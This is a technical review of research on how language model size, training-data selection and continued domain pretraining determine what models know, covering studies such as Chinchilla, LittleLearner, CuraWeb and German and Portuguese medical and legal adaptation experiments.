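The first four steps are sound if the facts are arbitrary. They establish a minimum size for a model that knows a lot, but a large model can still know very little. The last step is also weaker than it looks, because Li divides a model's parameters among facts, skills and language, and accepts that more compact skills could free space for facts. A better training method could then increase what a model of fixed size knows, even if each fact still takes as many parameters.

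Capacity that grows in proportion to model size is consistent with the log-linear fits on real models if obscure facts greatly outnumber famous ones. If each level of obscurity contains ten times as many facts as the one before, a model needs about ten times the capacity to hold one more level.

### Where the argument is weaker

Real facts are seldom completely arbitrary. Lu and colleagues found that models could sometimes give the correct details of companies absent from the training data. A company's name may include its region, which narrows down its longitude, and a fruit shop usually has less registered capital than an investment firm. Tax law has many such regularities. A filing deadline that always falls at the end of a month takes at most 3.6 bits to store, instead of the 8.5 bits needed to choose among 365 days.

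Models do not always exploit regularities, however. In Lu's experiments, learning a fact in both directions (from the company to its registration number and back) took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Learning the difference between two companies' longitudes also took as much capacity as learning an unrelated fact, although a model could in principle calculate it. Basareh and colleagues got a similar result when they tuned only two training settings, but with thorough tuning their models needed fewer parameters for data with predictable structure. The number of parameters needed to store a derivable fact therefore depends partly on the training method, which Li treats as irrelevant for facts.

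Skills also take up capacity. When Lu and colleagues trained models on facts together with tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, the models memorised fewer facts and did slightly worse on the tasks. A general-purpose model has to fit computer code, dozens of languages and conversational ability into the same parameters as specialised knowledge such as tax law.

Storing a fact is also different from being able to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, completed 95% to 98% of the facts. Without a chance to reason first, they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25% to 33% of the facts.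 Some of this difference must come from uneven standards, because a model needed to succeed on only one of two tasks to count as having stored a fact but on all four questions to count as knowing it. Even so, the gap between famous and obscure facts was a few points for storage and often more than 25 for recall, and it is not clear that more parameters would close the recall gap.

A model probably has far more storage than a professional exam requires. Suppose, for illustration, that a field of tax law contains a million arbitrary facts at 9 bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fill 4.5 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of a 10-billion-parameter model. Even at the junk-data rate of 0.05 bits, they would fill under 2% of it. Much of the exam also tests calculation and the application of rules, which Li says can be compressed. A small model therefore has room for the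 subject, and a poor score more likely means that its training rarely repeated the relevant facts, or that it cannot retrieve or apply them.

Larger general models could still do better on such an exam because they memorise training data faster, as earlier work cited by Basareh and colleagues shows. A large model may therefore learn a rule from so few exposures that a small one would retain nothing. This advantage is separate from the limit, and bits per parameter do not capture it because they are measured after hundreds of repetitions.

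The capacity figures therefore give an upper limit on what a model can know, but not how close any particular model comes to it. Cohere's Command R+ and Command A are almost the same size, so both have a limit of a little over 200 billion bits, yet Command A scored about 15 points higher on Li's obscure facts.

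## Pretraining experiments that vary size and data separately

Researchers who train models from scratch can separate the effects of size and data, because they decide how many parameters each model has and what text it is trained on. Their experiments show that extra parameters cause a model to learn more from the same text, mainly about things the text rarely mentions. Better-chosen text can help a model as much as having several times the parameters, and larger models gain little on subjects missing from their training text. These experiments are expensive, so nearly all the recent ones use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

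### A smaller model with more text

DeepMind's Gopher, a dense model from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for a better way to use the same amount of computation. With that amount fixed, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text.

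The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the lowest possible loss. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by having too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending a tenfold increase in computation on 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing both in equal proportion. By their estimate, Gopher was far too large for its computing budget, and the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

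Chinchilla was trained to test this, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla, the smaller model, did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. It also scored higher on closed-book questions about single facts, where extra parameters might have been expected to help most. It scored 35.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, compared with Gopher's 28.2%, and 73.2% on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 63.6%.

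Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead over Gopher shows that parameter count alone does not determine how much a model knows, but it does not show that 70 billion parameters are better than 280 billion. Gopher had about one token of training text per parameter and Chinchilla had 20. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a 280-billion-parameter model would need 5.9 trillion tokens, and 17 times Gopher's computation, to balance its size and training data. Their formula implies that such a model would beat Chinchilla. The team would have needed two more runs to separate the effects of size and data, one with Gopher's size and Chinchilla's text and one with the reverse. They also made slight changes to the training algorithm, the tokenizer and the mix of documents between the two models, so the lead is not purely an effect of longer training.

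According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule of training on 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often deliberately train them far beyond that ratio. Models of the same size can therefore differ several-fold in how much text they were trained on, as Llama 2 and Llama 3 did.

### More parameters with the same text

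If a small model can keep improving with more text, it might eventually catch up with a large one. The formula above puts a limit on this. When a model's size and text are in balance for its budget, the data penalty equals α/β times the size penalty, so its loss exceeds the floor by (1 + α/β) times its size penalty. A smaller model with unlimited text has no data penalty, but it still has its own size penalty, which is larger. The two losses are equal when the large model has

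(1 + α/β)^(1/α)

times as many parameters. Beyond that ratio, no amount of text lets the small model catch up. With the exponents from Hoffmann's fit, about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for text, the ratio is roughly 10.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) start from this kind of argument in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They use exponents of 0.46 and 0.51, which would put the ratio at about 4. They acknowledge that such power laws may not hold with unlimited data, so they also ran experiments to find out what a small model misses and why.

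Their simplest experiment trains small networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks, some common and some rare. Each task consists of features, the separate pieces of information a network needs to solve it. The researchers prove that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength.

Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the examples and its features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 1% and has a single feature of strength 1, so the utility of that feature is 0.01. Nine features of the common task have a higher utility, so a network with room for nine features learns nothing about the rare task, while a network with room for ten learns it completely. If the rare task made up 4% of the examples, room for five features would be enough, so quadrupling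 the task's frequency has the same effect here as doubling the network's room from five features to ten.

In the experiments, wider networks learned the rarer tasks, as the proof predicts. Training for ten times longer did not reduce the loss further.

Interference between tasks is part of the reason larger networks learn rare tasks better. Training adjusts a network after each batch of examples, so continued training on common tasks can erase what it has learned about a rare one. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for long periods, in one case 1,280 steps, and then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping the total number of examples the same. Small networks learned the task briefly but lost it before the next such batch. Large networks had already fitted the common tasks well, so those tasks produced only weak adjustments, and what the networks learned about the rare task accumulated.

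The researchers then tested the idea on real language models. They trained five models, nominally of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with tasks that could not appear in ordinary web text. For one task, they gave each of 100 random words a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example consisted of two of the words followed by a label word that showed how their values compared. The label "pony", for instance, meant that the first word had the lower value. The other task was to add the two hidden values and give the remainder after division by 100. Each task had 10,000 possible word pairs, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. The frequency of the tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples in every batch to one example in every ten batches.

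Larger models learned the tasks even when examples were too rare for the smaller models to learn from. They also answered correctly for word pairs they had never seen, so they had not just memorised examples. A model learned less from 100 examples given together once every 100 batches than from one example in every batch.

The team also compared the adjustments caused by ordinary text with those that would improve the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model the average was almost exactly 0, so ordinary text did not affect the task. In the 20-million-parameter model it was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, which kept disrupting what the model had learned.

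This experiment is the best controlled evidence that size itself causes models to learn more. It fits Li's results on obscure facts, where extra parameters helped most with facts that small models rarely retain. However, the largest model had under 5 billion parameters, and the models differed mainly in width. The added tasks involved rules about an arbitrary ordering of words, not isolated facts such as the founding year of a museum.

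Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in the training text could be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger. In their account, frequency can partly substitute for size, and a developer who cares about one domain can choose to include more of it in the training text.

### Removing a subject from the text

A topic that never appears in training has a frequency of zero, and zero times any strength is zero, so larger models should gain nothing on it unless they can work it out from what they did learn. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LittleLearner* by training models only on text suitable for American primary schools, up to grade 5 (age 10 or 11).

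They began with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and filtered it in five stages to remove documents with vocabulary that children learn late, documents that classifiers assigned to higher grades, and documents with notation such as exponents or integrals. They made the filter strict enough to keep out nearly everything more advanced, so it also rejected about 65% of the primary-school passages in a test set. It let through 2.48% of a separate set of 6,000 passages for older pupils, and the researchers found clearly advanced concepts in only three of those.

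The experiment used models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters, trained on about 80 billion tokens of this text. Each model had a control with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training method, but trained on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu pages.

The team tested factual knowledge with science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, sorted by whether the primary curriculum covers them. The filtered 5-billion model was much less accurate on questions beyond the curriculum, while its control did about equally well on both kinds. When asked what Schrödinger's cat is, the filtered model replied that it is "a cat with two faces".

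The comparison of sizes used school mathematics problems labelled by grade. Larger models did much better on problems within the primary curriculum. Size helped somewhat in grades 6 and 7, where many problems still rely on primary-school arithmetic. In grade 8, the filtered models scored close to zero at all three sizes. After some training on example answers, the 5-billion-parameter model solved 34.0% of primary-school problems and 6.0% of harder ones. Showing it three worked examples before each question changed these scores to 36.8% and 5.9%.

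A further pair of models with 2 billion parameters gives an idea of how much the missing text lowered scores. On problems beyond the primary curriculum, the filtered model scored 1.1% and its control 4.6%. When the researchers split numbers into single digits, which makes arithmetic easier for a model, the scores rose to 1.8% and 10.3%. The control improved far more because its training text contained the relevant mathematics.

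The size of the gap at the top end is less clear. The researchers also let the 5-billion models try each grade 8 problem 1,024 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. According to the main text, the filtered model solved fewer than half as many problems as its control, but according to the appendix it solved about two thirds as many. With so many attempts, some correct answers are probably lucky guesses, which would narrow the gap.

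At 0.6 billion parameters, the smallest size, the filtered model beat its control on primary-school mathematics. Li, Zeller and colleagues attribute this to algebra and calculus not taking up its limited capacity. The advantage disappeared at the larger sizes. Focusing the training text on one domain therefore seems to help small models most, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that facts and skills compete for the same parameters.

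The team also tried to improve the 5-billion-parameter models through post-training, first on about 46 million tokens of example answers and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Both models then scored higher on primary-school problems. On harder problems, the control improved considerably but the filtered model improved only slightly, even when the reinforcement learning included those harder problems. Post-training mostly brought out abilities that the models had already gained in pretraining. But the amount of post-training was tiny compared with the 80 billion tokens of pretraining, so the experiment does not rule out the possibility that far more post-training would teach the missing mathematics.

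The study's main weakness is its narrow range of model sizes. The largest model is only about eight times the size of the smallest, and accuracy close to zero can hide real progress until a model crosses some threshold. The study also tests mathematics, where a model might work out some grade 8 methods from simpler ones. It could not work out who Schrödinger was in the same way, so a lack of relevant training data should limit scores on arbitrary facts at least as firmly as it did in this experiment.

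*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies the same method to safety by filtering the pretraining data of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Its central finding is that filtering produces safeguards that are hard to remove by tampering. This would be expected if a model trained without the relevant documents lacks the knowledge, rather than merely refusing to use it.

### Different text at the same size

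Developers more often choose between ways of selecting text from the web than make a change as extreme as removing a whole subject. Most of the web is advertising, duplicates or badly written pages. Two public collections set the standard for this selection work. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced a collection of 15 trillion tokens and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, with 1.3 trillion. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM. Both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM use a trained classifier to pick out good documents.

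Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuraWeb* that such classifiers select too narrowly. Their collection, built at the Chinese company Meituan, combines quality scores with a measure of variety. It also relaxes standard filtering rules that discard scientific pages because they contain many symbols. The relaxed rules kept 87% of the documents at that stage, compared with the 33% that the standard rules would have kept.

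To compare collections of training data, the team trained five 3-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and training settings, each on 200 billion tokens from a different collection. The average in the last column covers ten tests, including the four others in the table.

| Training text | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | OpenBookQA | SciQ | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 28.0% | 9.2% | 44.2% | 90.2% | 44.3% |
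| Nemotron-CC | 36.3% | 10.0% | 40.3% | 92.1% | 45.7% |
| DCLM | 39.2% | 11.1% | 41.8% | 90.3% | 46.3% |
| Dolma 3 | 40.6% | 12.1% | 40.6% | 88.7% | 45.3% |
| CuraWeb | 47.2% | 14.9% | 43.9% | 90.9% | 48.1% |

The MMLU scores span 19 points, although the models have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens. CuraWeb leads the next best collection by 6.6 points. Averaged over the ten tests, its lead over DCLM is only 1.8 points, and the lead was still about 2 points when the team extended both runs to a trillion tokens.

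The range of MMLU scores can't be attributed entirely to differences in knowledge. FineWeb-Edu comes last on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but first on OpenBookQA, which asks about elementary science. The software the team used normally scores OpenBookQA and SciQ without listing the options, whereas MMLU asks for a letter, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice with that format matters a great deal. FineWeb-Edu may do badly on MMLU because it contains fewer multiple-choice quizzes.

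Another experiment, in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), compared two versions of a model that differed only in the last phase of pretraining. In that phase, one version was trained only on natural text, and the other on a mix that included 7% instruction data, meaning questions or requests with answers. The instruction data raised the MMLU score by about 7 points, as much as CuraWeb's lead over its nearest rival, although it made up only a small part of the training text. The questions may have taught the model some facts, but most of the gain probably came from practice at answering.

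CuraWeb's selection methods have a more specific drawback for professional exams. Its makers remove groups of pages that share a template and differ only in a few values, such as pages that calculate tax rates for different jurisdictions, because they consider pages with the same meaning redundant. That may be true for a general model, but those values are the facts a tax exam tests. However, CuraWeb covers more varied subjects than FineWeb-Edu, which its makers describe as having little on law and business. A model's knowledge of a domain can therefore depend on decisions made without that domain in mind.

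The CuraWeb comparison includes only one model size, so it can't show how much larger a model would have to be to match the gain from better text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) allows a rough estimate. The data company DatologyAI trained models on its own collection, which includes text rewritten by language models, and on several rival collections, using 180 billion tokens for each model. Its 3-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model trained on each rival collection except the strongest. Compared with those weaker collections, DatologyAI's data therefore had the same effect as making the model at least 2.7 times larger.

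The company's 1-billion-parameter model similarly beat all but one of the 3-billion models. That comparison is less fair because the smaller model was trained on a trillion tokens and the larger ones on 180 billion. In addition, many of the 14 tests are on common sense and reading, so they measure little specialised knowledge. BeyondWeb and CuraWeb both come from teams evaluating their own product, which gives those teams a strong incentive to look for the settings in which it does best.

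### Learning faster or learning more

Better text might only help a model learn sooner, in which case a developer with enough computation could do without it. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish acceleration, where a model reaches the same performance with less text, from advancement, where its best attainable performance improves.

Their main theoretical result is that if the training text has the same make-up as the test text, a model that minimises the loss on one also minimises the loss on the other, so selecting the data differently can speed up training but cannot improve the final result. Selection can improve the final result only by reducing a mismatch between the training and test text.

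The team checked this with models of 160 million and 1.1 billion parameters, trained on text from seven sources such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. They compared giving every source an equal share of the training text with several methods of choosing the shares. The table gives the perplexity for one of these methods, TANDEM. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

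| Setting | 160 million, equal shares | 160 million, chosen shares | 1.1 billion, equal shares | 1.1 billion, chosen shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text matches the target | 19.7 | 19.7 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| Only 300 million distinct tokens available | 28.6 | 26.0 | 28.1 | 25.9 |
| Target source absent from training | 49.2 | 40.2 | 40.0 | 34.7 |

When the training text matched the target, larger models did better, but adjusting the mix of text did not help. One method of choosing the mix led by 3.5 points partway through training, but its lead later disappeared. When text was scarce, a model seven times larger did hardly any better because both models were repeating the same documents, whereas changing the mix lowered perplexity for both.

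In the last setting, the researchers removed the web collection CommonCrawl from the sources and used it as the target. The small model with chosen shares did about as well as the large model with equal shares, so the size-equivalent gain was almost 7. Perplexity also improved more for the small model (9.0) than for the large one (5.3). Similarly, specialised text gave the smallest LittleLearner model an advantage but not the larger ones.

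The removed source, CommonCrawl, was easy to replace with similar text. The small model's perplexity on CommonCrawl was 42.7 when CommonCrawl was among its training sources and 49.2 when it was left out. Giving more weight to related sources, chiefly another web collection called C4, lowered it to 40.2. Leaving out one collection does little harm if similar material elsewhere in the training text can be given more weight. LittleLearner's filter was so effective because it removed advanced subjects from every document.

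A professional exam probably resembles the last setting more than the first, because general web text contains little tax law or accounting. If so, the theory predicts that better-chosen text can improve the final result as well as speed up learning. However, the models were very small, and perplexity on web pages is a very indirect measure of exam performance.

The researchers found the same pattern with test scores in mathematics. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and it averaged 17.2% on eight tests. Choosing the 60% of tokens most useful for word problems raised the average to 31.3%, while choosing the 60% most useful for text like the web pages themselves gave only 17.5%. In intermediate cases, the gain grew steadily as the target text differed more from the web pages.

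Training methods can also speed up learning. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who co-wrote the study of invented people, later added small extra layers, called Canon layers, to the Llama architecture. In a comparison at 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, the modified model matched the ordinary model's best MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. The saving was at least as large as at the two smaller sizes tested. Such a saving helps developers who cannot afford to train until the gains run out, just as more text would.

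Improvements in training method do not raise all scores equally. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) tested a method that changes how much weight training gives to errors on different kinds of text. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters were trained on the same 120 billion tokens, one with the method and one without. The method raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 37.0% to 50.6%, but raised the MMLU score only from 34.0% to 34.4%. With a different mix of text, it raised the GSM8K score from 26.8% to 41.6% and left the MMLU score unchanged.

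This fits Li's argument that better training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. However, 34% on a four-option test is not far above guessing, so MMLU may not be sensitive enough to detect a small gain in knowledge at this size.

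## Adding domain data to an existing model

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model from scratch, so most of those that want a specialist model train an existing general model further on documents from their field. This usually raises exam scores by several points. In a German medical study, the gain was roughly equal to that from making the model about 1.7 times larger, and around half of it appeared even when the added text had almost nothing to do with medicine.

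### How continued pretraining works

Continued pretraining uses the same procedure as pretraining, so a developer's first decision is which documents to use. Most developers lack enough specialist text of their own and often extract it from a web collection. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, started from the German part of FineWeb2, which has 428 million documents. A general model, Mixtral, labelled about 260,000 of them as medical or not, and three people checked 100 of the labels, agreeing with about 91. The team then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, because running Mixtral on the whole collection would have cost too much. They set the classifier to be strict, so about 95% of what it kept was medical by Mixtral's labels, but it missed a fifth of the medical documents. It kept 7.3 million documents,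 under 2% of the total, containing roughly 10 billion tokens.

The next decision is how long to train. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, published in November 2026, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tested models at 18 points during training on this corpus and fitted a curve to the scores:

score = start + (limit − start) × (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of domain tokens seen so far and τ sets how quickly the gains level off. A model reaches 90% of its total gain after τ × ln 10 tokens. For exam scores, the median for this 90% point was 3.5 billion tokens, which implies that half the gain came in about the first billion. Estimates for individual models were imprecise, and in the Qwen3 family they ranged from 2.6 to 6.3 billion.

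Training a model on one subject weakens its other skills, because the training adjusts it only to predict text on that subject better. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the usual remedy is to mix in general text. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) at the Japanese company Hitachi trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the manuals for JP1, Hitachi's IT management software. The manuals came to only 18.3 million tokens, and the team added about nine times as much general Japanese text. Without the general text, the model memorised the manuals slightly better but wrote worse answers.

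Training a chat model on raw documents also weakens its ability to follow instructions, and developers have two ways to restore it. One is further post-training. The Hitachi team used 12,305 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 had generated from the manuals, and going through these once instead of three times again gave better memorisation but worse answers. The other is merging, which combines the parameters of the newly trained model with those of the original and needs no more training. Doll's team merged their models with this formula:

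merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × original + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × trained

Ω is the angle between the two lists of parameters, and t runs from 0 (all original) to 1 (all trained). A plain average of two lists that point in different directions is smaller in magnitude than either of them, which the formula avoids. The team varied t from layer to layer, so some parts of the merged model came almost entirely from the original and others almost entirely from the trained version.

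The Hitachi experiment tested the models on ten real support questions that service desk staff had passed on to experts because they were too hard. The original model did much better when the researchers put the relevant manual passages in its prompt. After three passes through the training text, the new model did as well without the passages as the original had done with them, so training had supplied the missing facts. Its success rate was still only 39%, because many questions required it to combine several facts into a conclusion. When the researchers supplied the conclusion as well, the rate rose substantially. The test was small, but the results suggest that continued pretraining helps most with exam questions that require recalling a fact and least with those that require several steps of reasoning.

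### German medical models from 7 to 24 billion parameters

In their April study, Doll and colleagues trained three general models on two passes through the medical corpus, then merged each trained model with its original version. The table shows average accuracy on four German multiple-choice medical tests, with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

| Model | Parameters | Original | After medical text | After merging |
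|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.3 billion | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 billion | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small | 23.6 billion | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

Adaptation raised the Qwen model's score by 6.2 points, closing about half of its 12.9-point gap to the original Mistral Small. The scores of the two original models imply a slope of about 26 points per tenfold increase in size, so the gain is equivalent to increasing the model's size by a factor of about 1.7. This estimate is very rough because the slope comes from only two models, made by different developers, but it is well below the factor of nearly 4 estimated for SteuerLLM, whose training also included 1.5 million example answers.

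The gap narrowed more on some tests than on others. The adapted Qwen scored 65% on anatomy against 67% for Mistral Small, and 76% on clinical knowledge against 79%. On MedQA, a translated set of US medical licensing exam questions that often describe a patient at length, it still trailed, scoring 54% against 69%.

To measure how much of the gain came from medical text, the team trained another copy of Qwen on the same amount of unfiltered German web text, in which only 0.9% of documents were medical. After merging, this control averaged 62.9%, a gain of 3.9 points, compared with 6.2 for the medical version. Without merging, the control gained 2.6 points and the medical version 5.8. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from additional training on German text or from merging, and the choice of medical documents added only about 2 to 3 points. On MedQA the two versions scored almost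 the same.

The improvement looked larger on written answers. GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of answers to medical questions and chose the better one. The original Qwen won 9% of its comparisons with Mistral Small and the adapted version won 31%, a 3.5-fold increase that the paper's abstract highlights. Mistral Small, the larger model, still won most of the time. The adapted 7-billion-parameter models also wrote longer answers, and an automatic judge may reward length or a medical tone as well as accuracy.

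The same recipe had different side effects on different models. GPT-4.1 checked 216 answers from each model for common faults. The adapted Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of them, up from 12 for the original, and the number with spelling errors or malformed words rose from 85 to 125. Qwen did not start mixing languages, and the number of its answers with spelling errors fell from 118 to 41. Mistral Small gained 3 points on the exams but lost to the original when the judge compared their written answers. The team suspects this was partly because they had not tuned the merging settings for a model of that size.

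### Which sizes gain most from the same text

The November study by Doll and colleagues is better suited to comparing sizes. It covers eight models from two families, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained in one pass over the same 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, followed by merging.

Exam gains did not vary consistently with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the largest model (7 billion parameters) had the largest relative gain, while in the Qwen3 family the smallest (0.6 billion) did. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended slightly below its starting score, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score hardly changed. Absolute accuracy still depended mainly on size.

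GPT-5-mini judged the written answers, comparing each adapted model with its original. The researchers published the gain per unit of computation, and multiplying this by the computation used gives the gain per token. A gain of 13 points means GPT-5-mini's preference score for the adapted model was 63%, where 50% means no difference.

| Model | Computation (10²⁰ operations) | Gain per 10²⁰ operations | Total gain | Gain per billion tokens |
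|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.20 | 63 points | 13 points | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.00 | 5 points | 20 points | 2.1 points |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.25 | 46 points | 11 points | 1.2 points |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2.06 | 4 points | 8 points | 0.9 points |

The larger model gained more per token in one family and less in the other. The smallest models gained more than ten times as much per unit of computation, simply because small models need less computation to process each token. The table omits Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters because it ended with a slightly lower score than the original model.

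Doll and colleagues also compared each adapted model with the next larger general model in its family and concluded that larger models close more of the gap. On the exams, the adapted Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached about 85% of the next model's accuracy, while those with 4 and 8 billion reached more than 92.5%. But the steps between sizes also shrink as the models grow, from 2.8 times the size of the 0.6-billion model to only about 1.8 times the size of the 8-billion one, so the bigger models would score closer to the next model even without medical training.

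The written answers have a similar problem. The preference score of the 3-billion Qwen2.5 model against the 7-billion one rose from 0.07 to 0.16, and that of the 7-billion model against the 14-billion one rose from 0.26 to 0.46. The second rise is about twice as large in score, but the two are almost the same in odds, which increased about 2.5 and 2.4 times. The 7-billion model started nearer the middle of the scale, where the same improvement in odds moves the score further.

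The preference scores reached 90% of their gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, half as many as exam scores needed. Ratings for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while ratings for factual accuracy kept rising to the end of training. A model can apparently pick up the style of medical writing well before it has learned much medicine, which matters for anyone who judges a specialised model by reading its answers. With only six models to compare, the difference in timing just misses statistical significance (p = 0.06).

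### Specialised or general text for the same computation

*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) found that specialised data did not matter less as models grew. The researchers had expected that it would, because a larger model has more room and so might be able to learn both a field and everything else from unfiltered text.

One study further trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web text. From about 58 billion tokens, filters like those in the German study selected 8.4 billion each for law, medicine and accounting. Every training run used 58.7 billion tokens, which meant one pass through the unfiltered text or seven passes through one of the specialised sets. The models were tested on Brazil's bar exam, accountancy exam and exam for doctors trained abroad, all from 2023 and 2024.

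The researchers measured perplexity on the correct answer letter instead of accuracy. For a single question, this is one divided by the probability the model gives to the right letter, so a model that gives four options equal probability has a perplexity of 4. Training on specialised text gave a lower perplexity than training on general text at every model size and in all three fields. As the models grew, the advantage stayed about the same in law and appeared to increase in medicine and accounting. Perplexity can fall without the model getting more answers right, so the results do not show how many extra marks the specialised models would earn.

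The specialised legal models also reached their best results with less computation than the general models, 1.6 times less at 1.5 billion parameters and 4.3 times less at 14 billion. Malaquias Junior and colleagues take this as a sign that specialisation becomes more efficient with size, but the larger specialised model may instead have run short of legal text. It peaked after 12.6 billion tokens, or one and a half passes through the text, while the smaller one peaked after 33.6 billion, or four passes. Both general models needed about 54 billion tokens, so they were still improving close to the end of the budget. A larger model may get what it can from a small collection sooner, after which repetition does more harm than good. If so, the 14-billion-parameter model might have gained more from a larger collection.

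The team also tested whether their filters had merely picked out better-written pages. On Portuguese exams in other subjects, the models trained on unfiltered text did better, so the filtered models' advantage in law, medicine and accounting comes from the subject matter.

Much more domain text can produce much larger gains. Malaquias Junior and colleagues cite Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on programming code. After 500 billion tokens of code, the 7-billion-parameter version matched the general 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on code tests, a size-equivalent gain of 10. It was trained on more than fifty times as much domain text as the German medical models. Programming is also largely a skill, which a model can learn from many different examples, and few professions have published hundreds of billions of tokens.

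### Whether there is a minimum size

At the opposite extreme, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, trained a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 29.5 billion tokens of general text, then continued training on a collection called MedFineWeb. Perplexity on held-out text from this collection halved, from 27.3 to 13.6. The loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, fell by about a fifth, from 3.31 to 2.61.

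Over the first 1.26 billion tokens of training, the average score on three medical tests rose only from 29.9% to 30.0%. Random guessing would score about 28%, because two of the tests have four options per question and one has three. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model learned the form of medical language but had too little capacity to store the facts.

That reading is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers did not give a larger model the same training, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the text. They built MedFineWeb from a pool of 2 million passages of general web text, keeping the half most similar to each of three sets of medical questions. If English web text resembles German, where Doll's strict filter kept under 2% of documents, most of what remained was also not about medicine. Rahman and colleagues report almost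 no overlap between the three selections, but three sets of a million passages from a pool of 2 million must include at least a million repeats.

The storage experiments with invented people are also inconclusive. A model of this size could hold about 22 million facts of 9 bits each at 2 bits per parameter, far more than the exams need, but only about 560,000 at the 0.05 bits per parameter measured when most of the training text was junk.

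Other results suggest that any minimum model size depends on the test and on the earlier training. Malaquias Junior and colleagues left out models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters because they did no better than chance on the Brazilian exams. Yet Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters had the largest relative exam gain in its family from German medical text, while Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion, which had different pretraining, gained nothing.

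### Specialists against newer general models

A specialised model also has to compete with general models released after its developers planned it. The best-known case is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. Bloomberg pretrained it from scratch on about 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. On financial tasks, it scored higher than the open general models Bloomberg compared it with, including BLOOM, which had 3.5 times as many parameters.

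OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared it with BloombergGPT. On ConvFinQA, in which a model answers a series of questions that need arithmetic about extracts from company reports, GPT-4 scored 76% and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging the sentiment of financial news. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places in financial documents.

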